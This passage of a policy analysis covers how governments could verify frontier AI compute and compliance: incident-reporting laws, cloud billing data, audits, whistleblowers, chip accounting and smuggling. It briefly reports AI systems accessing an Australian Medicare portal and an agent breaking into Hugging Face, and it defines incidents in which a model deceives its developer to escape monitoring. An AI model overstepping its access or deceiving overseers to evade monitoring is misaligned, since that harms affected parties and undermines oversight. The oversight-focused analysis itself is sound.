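Incident reporting is narrow too. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, and Illinois gives them 72 hours once they have facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has happened. Both require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic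 risk. A developer that discovered its stolen weights on a foreign server might not have to file an incident report with the state if nobody had been hurt so far.

### The Medicare portal case

Self-reporting can be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI system accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

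Between one and three months passed before OpenAI knew. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government concerned. If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it had made the discovery on or after 26 August. It would have missed Illinois's 72-hour limit no matter when in August it made the discovery, assuming it understood at once what had happened.

But neither limit would probably have applied, because access to a portal is not a critical safety incident under these definitions unless it leads to serious harm or meets the test for deception. The state laws also require developers to report to state authorities, so a foreign government could be the last to find out. And because the deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, a company with poor internal monitoring gets more time to report than one that monitors its systems closely.

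One case can't show how often companies report late, and the dates alone don't establish that OpenAI was hiding anything. The case is also better evidence about incidents than about training. A company can overlook what one of its systems did on someone else's website, but it is unlikely to overlook a training run that occupies 10,000 chips for most of a year. If a run of that size goes unreported, the company more likely disputes the calculation or has decided not to report it.

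### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which hold their own records of the work. A provider knows who pays the bill, which chips the customer rented and for how long, and how the machines connect to one another. It also sees roughly how busy the machines are and how much data goes in and out. It can learn all this without opening the customer's files or reading the code.

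Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 50 days, or 12 million chip-hours. At the useful rate assumed earlier, that is enough for a training run of about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Even if every chip ran continuously at its 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 8.6 × 10^25. A regulator could therefore rule out a run above California's threshold in that period from the bill alone, but a European regulator would have reason to ask questions.

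The provider can also make a reasonable guess about the kind of work the chips are doing. Large training runs usually keep a fixed block of tightly connected chips busy day and night. Serving the public produces traffic that rises and falls with demand and comes from many outside addresses. Internal inference is harder to recognise, because it has no public traffic and may run around the clock. Training by trial and error can also look like inference, since the model spends much of its time generating answers. Unlike the transparency reports, billing data record these chip-hours whether or not the company releases the model. Confirming what the chips computed would take technical checks inside the data centre.

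None of the five systems in the table requires a cloud provider to report a domestic customer's training run. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Such a duty would be fairly easy to get around if each provider looked only at its own accounts. A customer could split a run of 10^26 operations between four providers, using about 17 million chip-hours at each. It would not have to connect the four sites, because it could train at the first provider for a few months, then copy the saved model to the second and carry on. Each provider would see only a quarter of the run, and then what looked like an ordinary customer leaving. The state laws add the stages together,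 so the legal total would be the same, but only the developer would have the information to calculate it.

Splitting work between accounts at one provider is easier to detect than splitting it across providers, because the accounts may share an owner, a payment card or a stream of data. To detect splitting across providers, a regulator would have to collect usage records from all of them and match customers by their real owners. This is probably feasible, but it would require reporting well below the legal threshold, which would cover many customers with no large model to report.

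Cloud companies also have a commercial objection. Several of the largest develop AI themselves, and a customer may not want a rival assessing its training plans. Sending only totals, and only to the regulator, would reduce this worry. The conflict of interest is worse when a developer owns its data centres, because it would then be reporting on itself. For those developers, the regulator needs another source of information, such as the electricity supplier, the chip seller or an on-site inspector.

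### Auditors, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Akerman, an American law firm, observes that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois will try to provide one by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

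The state receives a redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected that officials might obtain them. But if the company redacts the worst finding, officials may have to infer it from the description of the redaction. A bill in the New York State Senate would require an outside verifier to check whether the redactions were lawful.

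*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion piece for accountants, raises the more basic objection that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The timing supports this, since a developer with 100,000 H100s could start and finish about twelve runs of 10^26 operations between two annual audits. An auditor who arrives afterwards depends on logs that the company wrote and could have altered. A law could answer part of the objection by requiring developers to keep logs during training and give a copy to someone else. Illinois requires companies to keep documents, but its audit clause has no provision on logs of chip use.

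The audit tests compliance with the framework and disclosure duties, not whether the company has found and declared every model above the threshold. A company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold, or pretends to be, never hires an auditor.

There may also be too few people able to do the audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits but delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. California then dropped the requirement. Illinois allows about eighteen months from the governor's signature. Demand will at least start small, because few companies meet both tests.

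Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer, would address the delay by watching training and internal use as they happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to admitting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with access to a cluster's job schedule could notice an unexpected run within days and ask engineers about it while they still remember the details.

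Daily contact also makes evaluators easier to capture, because they may come to rely on the company for access, friendships and perhaps their next job. Bank supervisors who work inside the banks they supervise face the same problem, and rotating them helps. It would also help if someone other than the developer paid the evaluators. The larger weakness is legal, since a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can decide which clusters they see and can ask them to leave. Evaluators who need the company's permission to report to a regulator can know about a violation and be unable to do much about it.

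A third approach is the White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Tam's *United States* places the accord among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. The accord creates no legal penalty for a company that ignores it, but it began at once and covers companies across state lines, while the Illinois audits are more than a year away. It may also get the companies used to external audits before a law requires them.

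State law could make these voluntary promises partly enforceable. If a developer committed in its safety framework to hosting embedded evaluators, California could fine it for keeping them out. The developer could still amend the framework to drop the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so a regulator would at least learn about it.

| | When they look | Who sets the access | Who learns of a violation |
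|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Once a year | State law | The developer; the state gets a redacted report |
| Embedded evaluator | Continuously | The developer, for now | Depends on the agreement |
| Auditor under the accord | Depends on the company | The developer | Depends on the company |

Evaluators are best placed to observe how a developer uses compute, but auditors have the strongest legal right of access. A law could combine these advantages by giving evaluators the same statutory access as the Illinois auditor and requiring them to report directly to the state.

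### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by 1 December 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national system of audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is broader than most of the state duties because it applies even before a model is released.

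The introduced version would stop states from adding their own substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, which might preserve the Illinois audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her changes would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This work happens inside the company, where current reporting is most limited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

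A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the bill's two tests as training costs above $100 million at American cloud prices and at least $500 million in earnings from the system in the previous year. A cost threshold suits a verifier with access to invoices, but the amount of computation it represents changes with cloud prices. At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations at the useful rate used here, and at $1 it buys twice as many. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, so the penalty for a single day's violation could exceed California's maximum.

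The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Some members of Congress want executives to be personally responsible for what their companies report. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a proposed charter system that would require executives to sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. An executive who could go to prison has more reason to ask what the clusters are running than a company that could be fined $1 million. The proposal is still an outline, and Jayapal has not introduced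 it as a bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January, but a Republican president can still veto their bills.

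## What can insiders reveal, and who protects them?

Executives who must certify their company's compliance will ask their staff what the clusters are running, and the staff often know things that bills and power meters don't show. In the earlier example of a customer who rented 10,000 H100s for 50 days, the provider could only guess at the kind of work. An engineer on the project would know which model the chips were training, why the company moved the job to another provider halfway through, and whether the auditors saw the same logs as the engineers.

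A company that hides a training run usually has to keep two sets of records, a false one for the regulator and an accurate one that its engineers need to restart failed jobs and compare results. Technical checks might show that the declared records are inconsistent, but an employee can hand over the accurate ones.

Insiders can also supply evidence of intent, which many penalties depend on. California does not punish a false statement made in good faith, so the Attorney General may need evidence that the developer knew its figure was wrong. One message with instructions to leave a run out of the official total could decide such a case. Lawfare describes a similar problem in American export controls. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties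 without evidence that a company knew of the violation.

Sometimes no insider comes forward, or none knows enough. TSMC made chips that reached the sanctioned Chinese company Huawei through front companies. The research firm TechInsights discovered this when it examined a Huawei chip. By the time TSMC reported the violation, millions of chips had gone to China.

### Why people report

There is little research on what makes insiders speak up. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. For each case they read interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields on the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Where the sources left a point unclear, the study gives a range, from counting none of the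 unknown cases to counting all of them.

| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower had at least a partly moral motive | at least 87% |
| Whistleblower had a financial motive | 27% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

The figure for money is probably too low to guide policy, because only four of the thirty used a legal process that could have paid them. The figure for anonymity is also suspect, because both lists consist of well-known cases and anonymous informants rarely become famous.

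The sample has other biases. It includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it omits those who stayed silent out of fear and those whom the authorities ignored. About 73% of the cases happened in the United States. Beri and Baker tried to correct for accounts that flattered the whistleblowers' motives by comparing several sources and by looking at colleagues who knew but said nothing. Thirty cases still can't establish how often an AI engineer would report a violation, but they are better evidence of what makes reporting difficult. At least 40% of these whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

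Fast reporting matters more for compute than for most of the frauds in the sample. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date known, it typically lasted about three years, whereas a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes only 29 days on 100,000 H100s. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of them went to someone inside the organisation first. An employee who spends a month deciding what to do, and another waiting for a manager to reply, may report a run too late for anyone to stop it, though a court could still fine the company.

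### Legal protection at a domestic developer

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue that a whistleblower law must address the specific ways an industry keeps its staff quiet. In AI these include the threat of losing equity, confidentiality agreements and the difficulty of proving why a company dismissed someone.

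California's SB 53 places reporting duties on developers and gives special protections to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These protections cover safety researchers but not contractors. They may not cover the engineers who schedule jobs on the cluster, who are more likely than safety researchers to notice an undeclared run. *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026) reports that internet freedom advocates think the law was weakened too much to protect whistleblowers effectively.

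Sayidali and colleagues object that the law protects a warning about safety only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. This is less of a problem for compute, because covered employees can also report a breach of the act itself, however small the danger. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law to the authorities. The engineer would therefore have some protection when reporting a false filing, but much less when reporting an alarming run that is legal.

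The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply nationwide and protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. No federal law currently limits training compute, so an employee reporting a large run would often have no federal violation to point to. Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements now discourage staff from going to the government. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) includes independent contractors among those the bill would cover, but Sayidali and colleagues describe contractors as an addition in a later version.

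Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The European Union protects a wider group. Its general whistleblower directive, which since August 2026 also applies to breaches of the AI Act, covers contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but a European court would struggle to get that engineer's job back. The directive leaves national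 security and classified information to the member states, so it offers little protection to someone inside a government project.

### Paying for tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar share for AI whistleblowers, or a higher one if fines are too small to compensate them for the careers they give up.

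With the maximum Californian fine of $1 million, such an award would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. With the European fine of $1.5 billion from the earlier example, it would be $150 million to $450 million, though the EU has no such scheme. Suppose an employee has $2 million at stake, expects a one-in-five chance that a report leads to a collected fine, and would receive 30% of it. The expected award matches the $2 million only if the fine is at least $33 million. Awards give insiders little incentive to report where fines are low, so a legislature that wants them to come forward has to raise the fines as well.

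A whistleblower's award must be smaller than the company's fine. Otherwise, as Beri and Baker point out, an employee and a company could break the law together, pay the fine, collect the award and share the profit.

The Grassley bill would not pay whistleblowers. An employee might still earn an award under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets people sue on the government's behalf, but only if the company had defrauded the government. Lying about compute to win a federal contract might qualify, but simply failing to report a run would not.

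Congress has come closer to paying for tips about smuggled chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people who report export violations 10–30% of the resulting fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* notes that BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so a tip about a $100 million shipment could earn as much as $60 million. Foreigners would be eligible, which matters because most export violations happen abroad. In March 2025, authorities in Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

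But the award comes out of fines that BIS collects. Many smugglers work through small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia, and a reseller with no American assets may never pay. An employee who knows this has little financial reason to report the reseller. IAPS expects the scheme to work better against large server makers and distributors. According to IAPS, BIS's annual penalties since 2011 had a median of $29 million. In a median year, awards for all cases would total between $3 million and $9 million, so very large payments would be rare.

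The Senate passed the reward bill in May 2026, according to Senator Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a version by 43 votes to 1 in April, and FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no House action on that version since. The reward bill could also pass as part of the defence bill, but it was not among the three chip bills in the Senate's text, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. It would also lapse on 3 January.

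### When the government is the employer

All these protections depend on the government defending an employee against a company. In a covert state project, the government is the employer, and it also controls the police, the courts and the border. Telling a foreign verifier about the project is likely to be a serious crime, even in a democracy. Two of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity were Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who leaked American government secrets. Both were identified and went to prison. A Chinese verifier hoping for a tip from inside a secret American project would need someone willing to take the same risk.

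States also choose who learns the secret. They screen out people with foreign ties, debts or doubts, and keep most of the rest from knowing what their work is for. An informant who escapes may leave a family behind. Rewards can also work against the verifier. Since 2022, China's Ministry of State Security has paid people who report threats to national security, so a colleague might profit from turning in a would-be informant.

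The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme lasted a long time and employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1972 the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons but provided for no routine inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which claimed to develop medicines and vaccines while secretly working on weapons.

Outsiders had grounds for suspicion. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. Satellite images could show buildings, but a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look much the same from above.

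In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He could explain what the institutes were for and how they fitted together. By then the programme had run in breach of the convention for about fifteen years, and his account did not end it. Soviet hosts still denied everything when British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, brought further details to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year, more than two years after Pasechnik defected. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, the leader has only twelve months to detect cheating and respond.

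### How many insiders does it take?

If n people know about a violation and each has an independent chance r of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

| People who know | Each has a 0.2% chance a year | Each has a 0.02% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% |

The top left figure might describe a large company with ordinary staff, and the 2% figure might describe a project with a hundred vetted people. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. At 2% a year, the verifier would have to wait about 35 years for a 50% chance of a report. At the large company, the chance of a report during a 29-day run would still be only about 15%, though staff might also speak up while the company was preparing the run.

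In Gan's model, a 32% chance of timely detection deters cheating. A verifier relying on insiders alone would need about 190 of them to reach that chance at the higher rate, and about 1,900 at the lower. If the authorities acted in time on only half of the reports, the verifier would need roughly twice as many.

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, which colleagues in a secret project rarely do. They hear the same justification from the same leaders, and when one goes to prison, the others all learn of it. Suppose a project is equally likely to have an open culture, in which each of its 1,000 people has a 0.4% chance of reporting, or a closed one, in which nobody ever will. The average chance per person is still 0.2%, but the chance of a report in the first year falls from 86% to 49%. Waiting longer or hiring more people hardly raises it, because nobody in a closed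 project will report.

Insiders can also encourage one another to speak out. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the confidentiality agreements that kept them from speaking. Acting jointly makes a report more credible and retaliation harder. But insiders must first be able to find each other safely, which compartmentalization and surveillance are meant to prevent.

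The Soviet case suggests that 0.02% a year may be too high for a closed state. If the programme had an average of 20,000 staff over fifteen years and one in ten understood its purpose, that rate would predict about six informants. Only one senior scientist, Pasechnik, is known to have defected in that time. One informant in 30,000 person-years is a rate of about 0.003% a year, so even 1,000 insiders would give only about a 3% chance of an informant each year. This estimate is rough because both staff numbers are guesses and intelligence services may have had sources they never disclosed. AI researchers also travel and change employers far more than Soviet weapons scientists could, at least until a state stops them.

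### Searching for a covert research team

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check compliance with an agreement that banned some AI research as well as large training runs. He lists 28 possible methods and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against covert projects, partly because early research needs so little hardware. He cites an estimate by Barnett that developers could have produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. A single server could do that much work in under four days, and no known method could find every server of that size in the world.

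The researchers are easier to list. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, though his range runs from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom he counts. A verifier could watch for those who stop publishing or move to an employer with no obvious need for them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

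When researchers stop publishing, it is weaker evidence of covert work in a large field. Suppose a verifier follows 30,000 researchers and 5% stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons. A covert team of 100 would be hidden among 1,500 others. The team would be easier to notice if 40 of its members had left the same laboratory within a few months. Many company researchers publish little anyway, so a lack of papers from them would be almost no evidence.

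Financial intelligence can help when money crosses a border. Scher suggests using it to detect chip rentals and hiring. If a shell company pays a foreign cloud provider, or a farm-equipment firm pays AI researchers' salaries abroad, the payments leave records at banks the project's government doesn't control. A state can avoid leaving such records by buying domestic chips and paying its own staff from a secret budget.

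Interviews let insiders speak without first having to contact a foreign agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee AI interviews to prevent misconduct, but having an official in the room could also make it impossible to answer honestly. In 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without officials present, and to take interviewees and their families abroad. The inspectors still held their interviews inside Iraq, and war began four months after the Council's decision.

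It would be safer for inspectors to interview many people privately, each for the same length of time. If they spoke to 200 researchers and one disclosed something, the government couldn't tell from the schedule which one it was. To avoid exposing the source, inspectors would have to wait before acting or find a second reason to visit the site. Scher also considers lie detectors, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

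Asylum can protect informants after they come forward. Scher recommends extending it to their families, and Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States reserves for foreigners who help with criminal or terrorism cases. A visa doesn't help relatives who can't leave, so the offer works best for people who travel with their families or already live abroad. Governments could also prepare new identities and paid work in advance, because insiders with rare skills would otherwise have to give up their careers as well as their home countries.

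World leaders could also declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even for those following orders. Scher cites as precedent a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA told employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration might expose an agency acting without its government's knowledge. If the head of government ordered the project, staff would have good reason to ignore the declaration.

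### False and planted tips

Rewards also attract people who invent information, so an offer of asylum might bring forward fabricators as well as genuine sources like Pasechnik. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, later known by the code name Curveball, sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his account in its case for the 2003 invasion. Nobody found the laboratories, and in 2011 he admitted inventing them.

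The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. A tip that earns no award may still be true, since it can be too vague, duplicate an earlier one or take years to lead to a fine. Beri and Baker report criticism that the office that sorts the tips is understaffed, with 30 to 50 people doing the work. That is at least about 500 tips per person each year.

Suppose an AI office receives 1,000 tips in a year and 10 are true. If its investigators confirm 80% of the true tips and mistakenly confirm 2% of the false ones, they will have confirmed 8 real violations and about 20 that did not happen. Checking each tip against an independent signal, such as a site's power use, would remove most of the errors.

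For compliance, the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to a penalty. An honest company that expects a fine anyway has less reason to stay honest. If q is the chance that a compliant company gets fined, the earlier condition for deterrence becomes

(p − q) × F > G.

If false tips led to fines in 3% of cases where the company had complied, the detection rate needed to deter the company with a $50 billion turnover would rise from about 7% to about 10%. The SEC makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous reports. IAPS argues that people are unlikely to stage violations for the chip bill's reward, because the money comes only from penalties the wrongdoer pays.

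These safeguards work less well against a tip planted by a state, because its agent isn't after the reward and can lie under oath. A state might plant a tip to send inspectors to the wrong site, find out how they investigate, or get them into a rival's military laboratory. It can also choose a target that fits the other evidence, such as a real data centre with high power use and a legitimate purpose that its owner won't discuss. After a few embarrassing searches, governments may refuse the next request even if it is justified.

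A verifier can limit the damage by asking for details that only an insider would know and that inspectors can easily check, such as a chip's serial number or the layout of a room. It can also request a narrow set of records before demanding entry. Both steps take time, which helps a cheater who is close to finishing.

### What if AI systems do the research?

Scher warns that the number of people who know about a covert project may shrink. Most AI research currently needs both experts and compute, but once AI systems can do the experts' work, "only compute is needed". A covert project could then run copies of a model on its own chips and employ very few people. In the table above, cutting a vetted team from 100 people to 10 lowers the chance of a report from 2% a year to 0.2%.

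The argument is right about researchers but leaves out the support staff a project still needs to buy and install the chips, repair the cooling and guard the building. If a project kept 10 researchers and 300 support staff, and each had a 0.02% chance of reporting something in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 6%. That is higher than for the original 100 researchers alone, though the original project would have needed support staff too. An electrician could report where the building was and roughly how much equipment it held, though probably not what the chips were computing. The location may be enough for a verifier with a right to inspect.

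Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans were still important in AI research, though he expected this to change substantially within several years. He also wrote that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. For example, inspectors could scan everything a model writes for signs of banned research, which they could hardly do with everything a scientist writes. But they could do this only on chips they already monitor, and a covert project would use other chips.

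## Can chips be counted and followed?

A covert project would use chips that inspectors don't monitor, so the verifier needs to know whether such chips exist. Chip accounting compares the number of chips that factories have produced with the number whose owner and location the verifier knows:

unaccounted chips = produced − in stock or in transit − installed at known sites − retired

A result near zero would rule out any large covert project, even if a state could hide the building well. But the numbers come from different companies' records, and any mistake in those records changes the result.

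### From the factory to the scrapyard

The count begins at the foundry, the factory that prints chips onto silicon wafers for the companies that design them. A verifier can multiply the number of wafers by the number of chips on each, then subtract the chips that fail testing. Foundries keep their failure rates secret, so the verifier needs their cooperation or a legal order. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that foundries already have to send BIS quarterly reports on some of the designers they work for.

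Packaging companies then join each chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory and test the finished product. This is a good stage at which to count chips, because the number of memory stacks provides a second figure. An H100 uses five stacks, so a million H100s need five million stacks, which only three firms make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries and packaging companies, which BIS tightened in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. The new rule makes this presumption harder to rebut when the designer or its parent company is based in China or certain other countries, and the designer then generally needs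 official approval. Such a check might have stopped front companies from getting Huawei's chips made at TSMC.

Until the chips are sold, a few large firms hold all the records. Sales are harder to follow. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few big distributors. The distributors usually sell to resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller plans to divert them. But they do have to look into warning signs, and can't protect themselves by telling their sales staff not to ask.

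An auditor can pick a random sample of chips and trace each one through contracts, shipping papers, customs filings and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because traders can forge documents and hide who owns a company. Sometimes the papers don't record an export at all. The Wire China describes a buyer named Hsu who, according to his plea agreement, initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Nothing in the court documents implicates Lenovo, which said this was an ordinary sale within the United States to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork.

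Once chips are in a data centre, tracking them has to rely on the owner's inventory instead of the seller's records. American export filings show how many chips a customer has received in total, but not how many it still has. One programme required approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS abolished it in November 2026, along with the rest of a Biden-era framework that it had never enforced.

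Chips also wear out. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. That is only about five chips, so the rate is rough, but at that rate 20 million chips would need 90,000 replacements a year. An owner who wanted to hide working chips could report them as broken, so the verifier would have to see the broken chips or have someone it trusts destroy them.

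### How good is the public count?

No public register lists the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates their number from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total above 15 million H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which builds on that work, estimates that Google owns about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a total of about 20 million. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70%.

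A 1% error in a total of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000 H100s, each of which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The number of missing chips could be smaller than 200,000, because newer chips are faster than the H100. Epoch AI converts chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 200,000 H100-equivalents would be about 87,000 TPUv7s.

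The public count of AI chips is far from accurate to 1%. For Google's own chips alone, Epoch AI's interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference large enough to fill fourteen clusters of 100,000. Up to 6 million more belong to owners outside the five big American companies, and Epoch has no complete breakdown of the smaller owners. Its *AI Chip Owners* also tracks only who owns the chips, while most leading AI developers use chips that belong to someone else.

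A government can get a much more accurate chip count from companies under its own law. Google knows how many chips it has installed, and an American regulator with the right powers could demand the figure and check it on site. A Chinese verifier would have to rely on something like Epoch's estimate unless an agreement gave it access to Google's records.

### When a state makes its own chips

The formula starts with the number of chips produced, which a foreign verifier may not know if the suspected state has its own foundries. Epoch AI's count includes Huawei's chips, but only as an outside estimate. A foundry under state control has no reason to publish its output, and may have orders to understate it.

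Suppose a state factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 large chips on each. It would produce 240,000 working chips a month if 40% of them work, and 360,000 if 60% do. A verifier who knew the exact number of wafers but not which of these rates was right would be unsure about 120,000 chips every month. Even if each chip were only half as fast as an H100, the uncertainty would reach 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than two months.

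Sales by outside suppliers can narrow the range of estimates for a state's chip output. A factory can't process more wafers than its machines allow or finish more chips than it has memory for, so sales of machines and memory set a ceiling on output. The ceiling becomes less useful as the state learns to make its own machines and memory. Export controls on chipmaking equipment speed this up by giving the state a reason to replace foreign suppliers, though they also reduce how many chips it can make in the meantime.

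An agreement could let inspectors into chip factories to count the wafers going in and the packaged chips coming out. Inspectors would still have to consider undeclared factories, though these are harder to hide than data centres because they need specialised machines, chemicals and a large trained staff. Chips made before the inspectors arrived would remain uncounted, and the state would be the only source for their number.

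### What smuggling shows

A covert state project would have to obtain controlled chips without the manufacturer's government knowing where they went, and smugglers have already done much of this. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

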